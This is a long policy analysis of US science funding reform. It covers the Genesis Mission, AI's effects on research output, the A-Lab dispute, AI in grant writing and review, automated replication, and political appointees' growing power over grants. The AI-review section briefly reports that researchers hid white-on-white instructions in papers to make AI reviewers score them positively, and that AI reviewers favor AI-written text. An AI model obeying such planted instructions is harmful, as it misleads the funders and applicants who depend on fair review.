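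If the awards began in 2027 and benefits took as long to appear as they did at HHMI, the first useful results would arrive around 2033.

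## What AI adds to research and what it needs from funders

Golden tickets and fast grants are ways to pick better projects. Kratsios also expects AI to get more out of every project an agency picks, and the administration has quantified the gain it hopes for.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the executive order that created the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Energy Department leads the mission, largely because the department already owns much of the equipment. Its 17 national laboratories have about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians and run supercomputers, particle accelerators and powerful X-ray sources. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

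Gil's staff are mainly building the American Science and Security Platform. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a shared system of supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models trained on those datasets, and tools for automated research. In the ideal case, a model generates a thousand candidate materials, a supercomputer simulates them, a robotic laboratory makes the best ten, and the results go back into the model. The mission's technical director, Brian Spears, calls these "closed, self-reinforcing loops" in GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research*. The first funding round gave 342 organizations access to the American Science Cloud, which connects the data, models and computers.

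Trump's order gave the Department of Energy 240 days to review its robotic laboratories and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one national challenge, according to ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. The department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), which refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", reports that by its first anniversary the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions and a list of 33 challenges. One project, GridFM 2.0, is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. Another brings in 32 partners to apply AI to designing, licensing, building and operating nuclear plants.

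CSIS lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among the private partners. Gil told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that the mission's consortium grew from about 40 organizations in July 2026 to around 70 in November. Industry has committed $2.5 billion, in forms such as computing and access to models. This help is valuable, but scientists could face high costs later if they build their work around one company's model and the free access ends.

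Trump's order relied on existing resources, and the $5 billion agencies have since pledged also comes from their own budgets. Gil says a shortage of money is limiting the mission. He also disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A $293 million call in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. If all 297 projects came from that call, about 6% of submissions succeeded, below even NIH's recent rate of 10%.

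Data may be as big an obstacle as money. Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets "AI-ready" will still take "a huge amount of effort". The work includes converting units, labeling columns and recording how each measurement was made. CSIS adds that the national laboratories use different networks and that universities keep much of the data from experiments done at the laboratories. It says that sharing this data requires legal agreements that a president cannot create by order.

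Rewarding scientists who share records of failed experiments is one of Kratsios's better ideas. A model trained only on published successes has little data on which recipes don't work, and scientists don't get promoted for organizing records of their failures.

### How to measure a doubling

Gil describes the goal in slightly different ways. In the Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), he promises to double the productivity of all American research and development. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), he refers to the productivity and impact of spending on science. Measuring discoveries per federal dollar would leave out the cost of the partners' $2.5 billion of computing, so productivity would appear to rise even if the extra resources explained the whole improvement.

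Doubling in ten years requires growth of 7.2% a year. Bloom and colleagues, whose study of chips and crops appears above, estimated that research productivity in the whole American economy has instead been halving about every 13 years. If that continued, productivity would fall to 59% of its present level in a decade, and AI would have to multiply productivity by 3.4 (2 ÷ 0.59) to reach the target.

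Papers per scientist would be the easiest measure to use but probably the worst. Kratsios himself warns that AI will make counts of papers and citations easy to game. Economic benefits are more meaningful, but much of the benefit from a discovery in 2030 would come long after the mission's deadline, because basic research takes about 20 years to have its greatest economic effect (Gerard, *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D*, 2026). Estimates of those benefits also vary widely with the method and data (Federation of American Scientists, *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, 2026).

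The department set the target before deciding how to measure progress towards it. In February 2026, three months after the launch, it was still asking more than 400 people from universities and philanthropies how to evaluate productivity and "AI-advantage". CSIS also considers the definition of research output unsettled, and wants the mission judged partly on whether it gets agencies, companies and universities to work together.

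A more modest test would be much easier to run. Suppose 600 teams of similar quality want time on the platform and there is room for 300. The department could choose the 300 by lottery, have all 600 teams state a milestone in advance, and count how many in each group reach it within three years. This would show whether the platform helps, though not whether the country's research had become twice as productive.

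### Why faster scientists may not mean faster science

Kratsios is more cautious about AI than the mission's slogan suggests, because he expects missing data, physical work and slow institutions to keep limiting research. For example, particle physicists already have plenty of theories but lack the observations to choose among them.

A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows how much these limits matter. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

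1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a five-year project involves two years of reading, coding, analysis and writing, and three years of building equipment, growing cells and waiting for approvals. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 3.2 years, a speedup of 1.56 times. If AI makes that part instantaneous, the project still takes three years. To double the speed of research, AI has to affect at least half of the time research takes.

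His other warning, that AI could help every scientist and still harm science, draws on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025). They observe that papers, researchers and funding have grown enormously, while progress by most measures has not. They infer that a shortage of papers is not holding science back, so using AI to produce more would be like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth.

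They also think AI could make the delay worse. Scientists often use machine learning without understanding how it goes wrong. A common error is "leakage", in which information about the right answers slips into the data used to train a model, so the model looks more accurate than it is. In a 2023 paper, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of this error affecting 294 papers across 17 fields.

Their deeper worry is that good predictions can lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the Sun circled the Earth kept improving their forecasts by adding circles to the planets' paths. An AI system could have added circles much faster and might have delayed the better theory.

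The argument depends on science having slowed, and the evidence for that is fairly strong if progress is measured per researcher. But AI could also help with the steps that hold research up, by finding errors or helping overloaded reviewers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and want funders to invest in such tools. They object to using AI mainly to increase output.

The largest test of the idea supports them, with some caveats. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026) trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI and applied it to 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

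To study science as a whole, Hao's team mapped papers by topic, with similar ones close together, and measured how far groups of papers spread out. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less. AI users seem to concentrate in areas that already have a lot of data.

The gains for individuals are probably exaggerated, because ambitious scientists with good computers are more likely to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. The narrowing is small, and some of it might be sensible if the crowded topics are the promising ones. Most of the papers predate AI systems that can plan and carry out a project. Still, Hao's team found the pattern that Kapoor and Narayanan feared, and funders could counter it by paying for data in fields that have little.

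Chatbots have already raised scientists' output. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million manuscripts that scientists had posted online. After scientists started writing with AI, they posted roughly a third more papers on one site and over half more on two others. Reviewers used to rely on sophisticated prose as a sign of a better paper, but among the AI-assisted papers it was a sign of a worse one.

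Good evidence from laboratories is scarcer. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) attracted wide attention for reporting that an AI tool had helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

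### The mathematical results of 2026

In mathematics, AI has advanced far beyond Kratsios's description. In July he wrote that AI could solve problems "at a graduate level" and had "begun to prove novel theorems". His best example was the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. More than twenty people had spent 18 months translating a proof into a form that a computer could check, and had got stuck. In September 2025 a startup used AI to finish the translation in three weeks.

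That was a new check of an old theorem, but AI has also produced new results. Two months before Kratsios's report came out, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 problems. In November, it proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI's paper formalizes the exponent in Lean, software that checks proofs, and outside researchers have re-proved the faster multiplication method OpenAI published in October.

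*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the website LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. This is collective progress, and the best evidence that AI does more than increase the number of papers.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a proof needs no new observations and a computer can often check it. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that the model made progress on about 9% of them. That is a very good result when a failed attempt uses only computing time. If each attempt required a $50,000 experiment, testing 4,000 ideas would cost $200 million, and a biologist could rarely be certain which of them had worked.

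Even in mathematics, AI results have to wait for people to check them. Only about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such checking. People have to read the rest. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. Even when a paper comes with code, someone has to confirm that the computer checked the intended statement and not an easier one.

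Some other sciences share part of this advantage. Kratsios says AI does best where there are many possible answers, plenty of orderly data and a clear way to score success. Predicting protein shapes met all three conditions, but only because scientists had spent decades measuring real proteins and putting the results in a public database. Funders who want similar success in other fields may have to pay for a database first.

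### Automated laboratories and the A-Lab dispute

Automated laboratories are meant to remove the delay that Amdahl's law describes by speeding up the physical work as well as the thinking. CSIS cites a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) describes how the robot, at the University of Liverpool, searched for mixtures that use light to make hydrogen from water. It found one six times as active as those it started with.

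The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had the harder job of making inorganic compounds that existed only as computer predictions. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients, and robots mixed the powders and heated them in furnaces. An AI system then identified each product from the way it scattered X-rays. If too little of the target had formed, the software tried another recipe.

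In 2023 Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues checked the evidence and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their main objection was that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds. A prediction may call for two metals in strictly alternating positions, while a known compound has the same metals mixed at random across those positions. The two can produce very similar X-ray patterns. The critics also found that the automated analysis of the patterns was unreliable. Ceder's team replied that it had wanted to show that a laboratory could run on its own, and accepted that a person could analyze the patterns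 better.

The robots worked, but if the critics are right, the interpretation of their results was wrong. The Liverpool robot only had to measure how much hydrogen was produced, a test of success almost as clear as those in mathematics, while the A-Lab had to identify materials nobody had seen before. Kratsios presents the A-Lab as a successful prototype and doesn't mention the dispute, although he argues in his own report that AI makes results easier to produce than to verify.

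He also writes that automated experiments could cut the time from discovering a material to using it "by an order of magnitude", from about 20 years to about two. That seems unlikely, because if discovery takes five of those years, automating it perfectly would still leave the 15 in which engineers scale up production, test for safety and persuade customers.

His advice that agencies use their buying power to get compatible instruments is more convincing. Scientists can spend months getting equipment from different manufacturers to exchange data, so compatible instruments would also help those who never use a robot.

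### AI in grant applications and grant review

Scientists have started using AI to write grant applications faster than agencies have decided what to do about it. In July 2025, after finding that one scientist had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, NIH announced that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" and would limit each scientist to six applications a year from September.

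The limit of six applications a year stops extreme cases but not a widespread increase. If 50,000 scientists who used to apply once a year start to apply twice, the total doubles while each of them stays well below the limit. The ban on AI-written applications is also hard to enforce, because it depends on what "substantially" means and on software that can detect AI writing.

AI may also be making proposals more alike. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied confidential proposals from two universities along with public NIH and NSF awards. Proposals with more AI writing more closely resembled work that the same agency had recently funded. At NIH they were also more likely to be funded, and those that were led to more papers, but not to more of the most-cited ones. Neither the higher success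 rate nor the increase in papers appeared at NSF. The study can't prove that AI caused the differences, but reformers who want bolder science should worry that AI could steer applicants toward the kind of work agencies already fund.

If AI writes more proposals, agencies will be tempted to have it review them too. Most trials of AI review so far have used papers instead of grant proposals. Liang, Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that about 31% of the points GPT-4 raised about papers in *Nature* journals also appeared in a human reviewer's report. The overlap between two human reviewers was about 29%. So even an old model could raise the kinds of points reviewers do, but the study doesn't show that it could tell which paper was better.

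In a randomized trial at a large AI conference in 2025, AI only commented on reviewers' drafts, pointing out vague or mistaken remarks. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. Grant agencies could do the same with little risk, because scientists would still judge the proposals.

AI reviewers have several known biases:

- **They favor AI writing.** Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between descriptions of products, papers and films. The models tended to prefer versions written by AI. A scientist who wrote her own proposal could lose for that reason.
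- **They may be too generous.** Latona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that at least 15.8% of reviews at one AI conference had involved AI. Those reviews gave higher scores, and a borderline paper that received one was 4.9 percentage points more likely to get in.
- **Applicants can manipulate them.** In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page, that told AI reviewers to be positive.

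Newer models may resist some of these tricks. A more lasting problem is that copies of one model share the same blind spots. Averaging nine scientists' scores cancels some of their errors because their opinions are partly independent, but asking one model nine times mostly repeats a single opinion. An agency could mistake the consistency of the model's scores for accuracy. If every agency used the same model, a scientist whose idea it undervalued would face the same judgment at each one. Kratsios wants several methods in order to avoid this.

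Training a model on past panel scores would not solve this. In the experiment by Boudreau and his colleagues, reviewers marked down highly novel proposals, and a model trained on such scores would presumably do the same. An agency could instead test whether AI scores predict the later results of old proposals. The test would need proposals whose results appeared after the model's training ended, because earlier results might be in its training data.

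Federal rules have so far focused on confidentiality. In June 2023 NIH barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques, because a reviewer who pastes a proposal into a chatbot may reveal an unpublished idea. In December 2023 NSF told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved, and encouraged applicants to disclose their own use of AI. An agency could keep proposals confidential by running a model on its own computers, but that would not remove the model's biases.

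Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation piloted a more limited use of AI, an algorithm that looks for immature biomedical proposals before peer review and suggests removing them, with people making the final decision. Human panels are also most reliable at identifying the weakest proposals. An agency that tries this should still send a random sample of the rejected proposals to a panel, to check whether the algorithm is screening out good ones.

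### Automated checking of published results

A funder's best use of AI may be to check finished research. Kratsios recommends a system in which AI agents rerun a paper's analysis. The system comes from *The Replication Engine* (2025), an IFP proposal by Abel Brodeur and Bruno Barbarioli.

AI has quickly become good at this. In 2024 Siegel, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues created CORE-Bench, a test in which AI agents must reproduce results from 90 papers using the original code and data. The best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 95% after Kapoor corrected some faulty grading, and he declared the test solved in December 2025.

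The papers in that test had available data and code that was known to run. Many papers are published without either, so an agent can't rerun their analyses. Funders can change this by making the release of code and data a condition of a grant.

A successful rerun also doesn't prove that the analysis was correct. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur et al., 2024) examined 110 economics and political science papers. It reproduced the results of more than 85% of them but found coding errors in about a quarter. If a scientist's code accidentally counts some patients twice, rerunning it will count them twice again. To catch such errors, an agent has to read the code critically and try other reasonable analyses, which is harder to grade than a rerun.

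Software can't repeat an experiment. Kratsios supports his case for automated checking with an estimate that irreproducible findings misdirect $28 billion a year in preclinical biomedical research, but many of those problems arise in the laboratory. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 of the experiments. None of the 193 was described in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the original scientists. Where the team could compare effect sizes, the new effect was typically 85% smaller than the original. An AI agent that reran the original statistics would probably have approved many of these papers.

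False alarms are another problem if journals and grant offices connect to such a system, as Kratsios recommends. Suppose 500 of 10,000 papers contain a serious error, and an AI checker catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound papers. It would flag 450 flawed papers and 475 sound ones. If an agency cut off grants based on flags alone, more than half of the cuts would punish scientists whose papers were sound. If it instead paid experts to examine the 925 flagged papers, they would find most of the errors while reading less than a tenth of the 10,000.

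## Who gains control over grants

Kratsios's proposals could shift power over grants from review panels to working scientists, to program officers, or to political appointees, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Supporters mostly imagine scientists and program officers using that power, while opponents expect the appointees to take it.

Golden tickets and regranting let working scientists choose what gets funded. Officials have little power over these scientists, whose jobs don't depend on the agency, but the scientists may favor friends and former students. Fast grants and the ARPA model give that choice to program officers, who usually know the field but work for the agency. Unlike scientists, appointees can claim the right to set priorities because they answer to an elected president, but they don't need to know any science.

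These methods differ in who first chooses which grants to fund, but an order Trump signed a year before Kratsios's report lets an appointee make the final decision under any of them.

### The August 2025 order

The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), covers "discretionary" grants, meaning those for which an agency chooses the winners. A research grant now has to pass four checks:

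1. A senior appointee, or someone the appointee designates, approves the call for proposals.
2. At least one expert in the field reviews the application. This can be a panel member, an outsider or the program officer.
3. Before the agency makes the award, the panel or program office discusses the application with an appointee or designee, who checks that it fits the law, the agency's priorities and "the national interest".
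4. Appointees review grants every year for progress and for consistency with the agency's priorities.

Appointees must use their "independent judgment" and may not "routinely defer" to anyone's recommendations. Where applicable, a grant must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". It must not promote "anti-American values", a term the order doesn't define. Other instructions, such as preferring universities with lower overhead and spreading money beyond "repeat players", are similar to ideas in Kratsios's later report.

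The order permits peer review as long as it remains "advisory". Panels were already advisory in law, since an NIH institute's director makes the final decision. But an appointee who routinely follows the panel's ranking now violates the order. The order also sets a minimum for expertise so low that one program officer could meet it, whereas an NIH panel may have twenty members.

All of this applies only as far as the law allows, a limit that matters most at NIH. By statute, an NIH institute normally can't award a grant with more than $50,000 of direct costs unless peer reviewers and its advisory council have recommended it. An appointee there would therefore struggle to fund a project that reviewers rejected, but can still block one they favored. NSF's review procedures depend more on the agency's own policies, which its leaders can change.

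How much the order changes depends on who reads the grants. Suppose an agency has 50,000 active grants and ten appointees, who spend 15 minutes a year on each grant. That takes 12,500 hours, or about seven months of full-time work for each appointee. They will have to delegate the job or search the grants for suspicious words. If they delegate it to career scientists, the order might change little. A word search is likely to produce more cases like one Vergano reports, in which Michael Green, a Duke student told to remove "DEI language", tried deleting the word "Black" from a study of why sick people don't seek care.

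The White House promised "more rigorous evaluation by political appointees and subject matter experts", according to *Trump signs order to boost federal oversight of grantmaking* in Becker's Hospital Review. In *President Trump Issues Sweeping Executive Order Giving Political Appointees Oversight* (2025), the American Association of Immunologists said the order would move authority from scientific experts and career civil servants to appointees. The order's text better supports the immunologists' reading, because it gives appointees a new duty to use their own judgment and gives experts no new powers.

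### The proposed rule on terminating grants

On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a regulation that would rewrite the Uniform Guidance, the common rulebook for federal grants. A regulation is harder to undo than the order, which any later president can revoke with a signature. OMB says in *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) that it wants to improve "transparency, accountability, and oversight".

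The proposal would write the appointees' review into regulation and require every program's goals to match the administration's priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). OMB's later changes to the rulebook would apply automatically to all the agencies that joined the proposal, which now have to adopt each change themselves.

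The proposal would also make grants easier to end. Agencies can already terminate a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". Under the new wording, they could do so whenever termination is in the agency's interest, judged by priorities "as they exist at the time of the termination", as Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* explains. A scientist could meet every milestone and still lose a grant because the agency's priorities had changed. The August order calls this "termination for convenience", a term from government purchasing. It suits purchases better than research, because a partly filled order of trucks is still useful, but an unfinished clinical study may be worth almost nothing.

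The clause would also weaken the long grants that Kratsios wants. If a grant has a 5% chance of termination each year, it has a 77% chance of lasting five years (0.95⁵) and a 70% chance of lasting seven. Committing all the money in the first year doesn't protect the grant if the agency can take back unspent money. Boston University told OMB that the changes would limit discovery "by injecting uncertainty" (BU Today, *BU Leaders Ask Federal Government to Reconsider Changes to Research Grants’ Approval*, 2026).

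OMB received almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). OMB had planned to finish the rule by 1 October, but Congress passed a temporary spending law that bars it from issuing this rule or "a substantially similar rule" through 11 December 2026. The bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The votes are weak evidence of opposition to the rule, because the same bill kept the government open.

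None of the proposed funding bills would extend the block, according to *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal by a society of geneticists. If Congress doesn't act, OMB can finish the rule after 11 December, although regulations normally take effect at least 30 days after publication.

The block stops OMB's rule but doesn't mention the August order or agencies' own policies. Universities and other groups warned Congress in November that the administration was already changing grant rules (Knott, 2026, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*). In its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, the American Institute of Biological Sciences reports that NSF has removed the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal from its own draft policy, but that other agencies are still adopting parts of the proposal.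 The institute wants Congress to cover agencies' actions too.

### How NIH and NSF now use scores

NIH made a separate change that affects far more applications. In November 2025 it told its institutes to stop using paylines, the percentile cut-offs for funding. Since January 2026, institutes have had to weigh the panel's assessment together with the agency's priorities, the scientist's career stage, the geographic spread of grants and other factors.

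The evidence on panels gives NIH a good argument for this. Fang and colleagues found that percentiles in this range predicted little about a grant's results, so choosing an applicant at the 12th percentile over one at the 9th because the first is young probably sacrifices little scientific quality. But a strict payline also made interference easy to notice. If an institute funds everything up to the 10th percentile, an applicant at the 6th who gets nothing knows that someone intervened. Without a payline, the same rejection could be an ordinary judgment about the balance of the portfolio.

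NSF never had paylines, but it has reduced the role of outside reviewers. In December 2025 it reportedly told staff that two reviews of a proposal could be enough, rather than the three it normally required, and that an employee could write one of them. This saves time, but it also gives more influence to the program officer, who can choose the reviewers and interpret their reviews.

| Measure | Who gains power | Status in early December 2026 |
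|---|---|---|
| August 2025 order | Political appointees | In force, but any president can revoke it |
| OMB's proposed rule | Political appointees | Blocked through 11 December |
| End of NIH paylines | Institute directors and program officers | In force since January 2026 |
| Fewer outside reviews at NSF | Program officers | Agency policy since December 2025 |
| Golden tickets and regranting | Working scientists | Ideas for agencies to test, with a pilot of the tickets at NSF |

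Appointees have gained their power through an order, while working scientists have so far been offered mainly experiments.

### The grants cancelled in 2025

The 2025 grant terminations are the best available evidence of how appointees use such discretion. NIH ended nearly 5,900 grants, about 12% of the roughly 50,000 it usually has under way. Vergano reports that the cuts fell disproportionately on younger researchers and women, although Kratsios wants to help early-career scientists. NSF ended about 1,700 more grants, mostly in the spring.

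Most of the termination letters said that the grant no longer matched the agency's priorities, often because it concerned diversity, gender identity, vaccine hesitancy or misinformation. Few criticized the quality of the work, which had already passed peer review. The administration also cut off grants, regardless of their subject, to whole universities, including Columbia and Harvard, which it accused of tolerating antisemitism.

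Researchers, health groups and 16 states sued NIH for terminating grants. In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the terminations in their cases were illegal because NIH had not explained them rationally and had never defined "DEI". NIH then restored roughly 900 grants.

In August the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that disputes over the money from terminated grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the government. A different 5–4 majority left in place Young's ruling against the policies behind the terminations. Only Justice Amy Coney Barrett was in both majorities.

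This split makes it harder to get a grant back. A judge in an ordinary court can strike down the policy but may be unable to restore the money. The Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally can't order an agency to restart a project. The scientist usually can't sue there, because the agreement is between the government and her university. The university may prefer not to sue if it depends on the same agency for hundreds of other grants.

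Constitutional claims have been more successful. In September 2025 Allison Burroughs, another judge in Boston, ruled that the administration had cut more than $2 billion of Harvard's research money partly to punish the university for its speech. The government appealed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and NIH to restore about 800 suspended grants at the University of California, Los Angeles. But in a case brought by 16 states, a judge in New York refused to order NSF to restore grants because he thought he probably lacked jurisdiction.

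Young's and Lin's orders alone restored about 1,700 grants, and Columbia, Brown and Cornell recovered others by settling with the administration. Restored grants are hard to count in full because public tallies often mix terminated grants with frozen ones, and an agency may restore a grant while appealing the order. In December 2025, NIH settled part of the Boston case by agreeing to review stalled applications through its normal process, without promising to fund them.

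A laboratory that has dismissed its technician and lost contact with patients may be unable to finish its study even if it gets its grant money back. A right to sue is therefore a weaker protection than a rule requiring an agency to give its reasons before it stops paying.

### Setting goals and choosing projects

Kratsios wants elected officials to set goals and scientists to do the research. The idea that elected officials should set the goals dates back at least to 1947, when President Truman vetoed the first bill to create NSF because a part-time board of private citizens would have chosen the agency's director. Congress gave that appointment to the president in the 1950 law that created NSF.

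Kratsios also claims Vannevar Bush's support, writing that Bush understood the need for political accountability. Bush did want his proposed foundation to be "responsible to the President and the Congress". But in the same passage he called for universities to have complete freedom over the "nature, scope, and methodology" of their research, which is more independence than Kratsios offers.

The August order fits Kratsios's principle only in part. His argument covers an appointee setting a goal, such as by approving a call for proposals on battery chemistry, but not choosing projects by discussing individual applications and rejecting one that answers the call.

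The order offers a better argument for some control over individual grants. Its examples include risky virus research in Wuhan, which it calls the likely source of the Covid-19 pandemic. Whatever the pandemic's origin, an elected government, rather than a panel of virologists, has the right to decide how much danger the public should accept. But the government doesn't need a general power to reject grants to do this. It can publish a rule for all dangerous experiments, so that scientists can read it before they apply and judges can interpret it.

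Critics value panels as a check on officials because officials must persuade outsiders before they can steer a grant to an ally. Seger (2025), in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, called the August order the "latest attempt to subvert" peer review. AIBS adds that Congress created and funds the programs, so letting officials end grants at will weakens Congress as well as panels.

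Appointees can have a large effect on research even if they reject very few grants. Suppose a panel recommends 500 grants, 20 of them on one controversial subject, and an appointee rejects ten of those 20. Only 2% of all the recommended grants are rejected, but the chance of success halves for anyone who works on that subject. Many will apply for something else the next year, and the appointee will then have little left to reject. A low number of rejections could therefore mean either that appointees are restrained or that scientists have stopped proposing work they expect to be rejected.

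### What the memorandum's safeguards cover

Kratsios and Vought include safeguards in the memorandum, writing that new funding methods must "strictly adhere" to agencies' legal powers and conflict-of-interest policies. They add that agencies should make sure every employee involved in funding decisions follows those policies.

These safeguards should help prevent private favoritism, such as a program officer funding a company she owns shares in or a reviewer giving a golden ticket to a collaborator. They matter even more for the outsiders Kratsios and Vought want to recruit, since an entrepreneur on a three-year term may be choosing among former partners and future employers.

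Conflict-of-interest rules and the requirement to stay within the law do little to prevent political favoritism. An appointee who rejects a climate study because he dislikes its likely conclusions has no financial or family interest in it, so he has no conflict of interest in the usual sense. The requirement to stay within the law doesn't help much either, because the August order directs him to apply the president's priorities.

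The law could also restrict the methods that give scientists more power. NIH could probably allow a golden ticket for a proposal that the panel reviewed and scored poorly, but a large regrant that no panel has seen might conflict with the $50,000 limit. Kratsios notes that NIH and NSF can avoid some constraints through "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from the ordinary grant rules. These would make experiments easier but could also remove some of the protections of ordinary grants.

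The appointees' review conflicts with several of the memorandum's aims, but the memorandum doesn't mention it. A fast grant should take less than a month, yet the order still requires someone to discuss it with an appointee or designee. The order also requires an "accountability mechanism" for the officials who select grants. An official who has to explain an odd-sounding project to an appointee every year has another reason to be cautious and choose a safe one, and Kratsios complains about that kind of caution.

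### How secure program officers are

Program officers could protect scientific judgment even if panels lost influence, but only if they can disagree with their superiors without losing their jobs. In February 2025 NSF dismissed 168 employees, about a tenth of its staff, and later reinstated about half. By early 2026 more than half of NIH's 27 institutes and centers had no permanent director. Acting directors may find it harder to resist pressure because their superiors can replace them with little notice.

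NSF has long filled many program officer posts with "rotators", scientists who come from universities for a few years. Kratsios and Vought want more such exchanges, but in May 2025 NSF planned to cut its rotators from 368 to 70. Rotators bring recent knowledge of their fields, and those on leave from a university can go back if they lose a dispute. Their short terms make them harder to judge, since a program officer who stays for three years leaves before any five-year grant she awards ends.

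The "genuine discretion" that Kratsios and Vought want for career program officers could make them easier to fire. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, issued a final rule on a new category of civil servants who influence policy and have weaker protection against firing. The president decides which jobs to move into it, and the office's guidance lists substantial discretion over grants as one sign that a job may qualify. An officer moved into this category would need courage to overrule a panel on scientific grounds when an appointee objected.

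### How to tell expert from political discretion

A scientist and an appointee can both overrule a panel and describe the decision as a matter of judgment. Outsiders could tell the difference if agencies recorded each departure from a panel's recommendation, including the panel's score, the name of the person who made the decision, the reason, and whether the program officer agreed. Other experts can check a reason such as "the reviewers misunderstood the method", but not one such as "not in the national interest".

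Patterns across many decisions would be more informative than any single decision. Suppose panels recommend 1,000 proposals, 200 of them on health differences between racial groups. If officials reject 30 of those 200 (15%) and 20 of the other 800 (2.5%), the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agency could still defend the gap if it had announced beforehand that it wanted less of this research, but not if the call for proposals had invited such research.

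Research on ARPA-E shows that such records are practical. Goldstein and Kearney could show that its managers favored proposals that divided reviewers only because the agency had kept scores for both funded and rejected proposals. Kratsios and Vought already ask agencies to build databases of applications, reviewers' scores and results. Adding the appointees' decisions would take little extra work, but Kratsios and Vought don't ask for this in the memorandum.

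The public doesn't see review panels' discussions or most of the proposals they reject, but NIH applicants normally receive the reviewers' written criticisms and can use them to improve their next application. The August order doesn't require appointees to give applicants any explanation. *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026) reports that OMB's rule would make grant review opaque, although OMB lists transparency among its aims.

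Agencies can't publish everything, because rejected proposals contain ideas that competitors could copy. But they could publish the number of overruled recommendations by subject and type of reason, and send each rejected applicant the full explanation. The Government Accountability Office could inspect a random sample of the confidential files for Congress and check that the stated reasons match the proposals.

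## Where the money has gone since July 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* wrote in July that the White House would redirect billions in research funds toward AI. Agencies have since promised billions, but mostly as plans or calls for proposals, and nearly half of the largest package comes from companies and charities. There is no good evidence yet that billions have moved from universities to AI or to individual scientists. However, universities can already see that NSF and NIH are making fewer grants.

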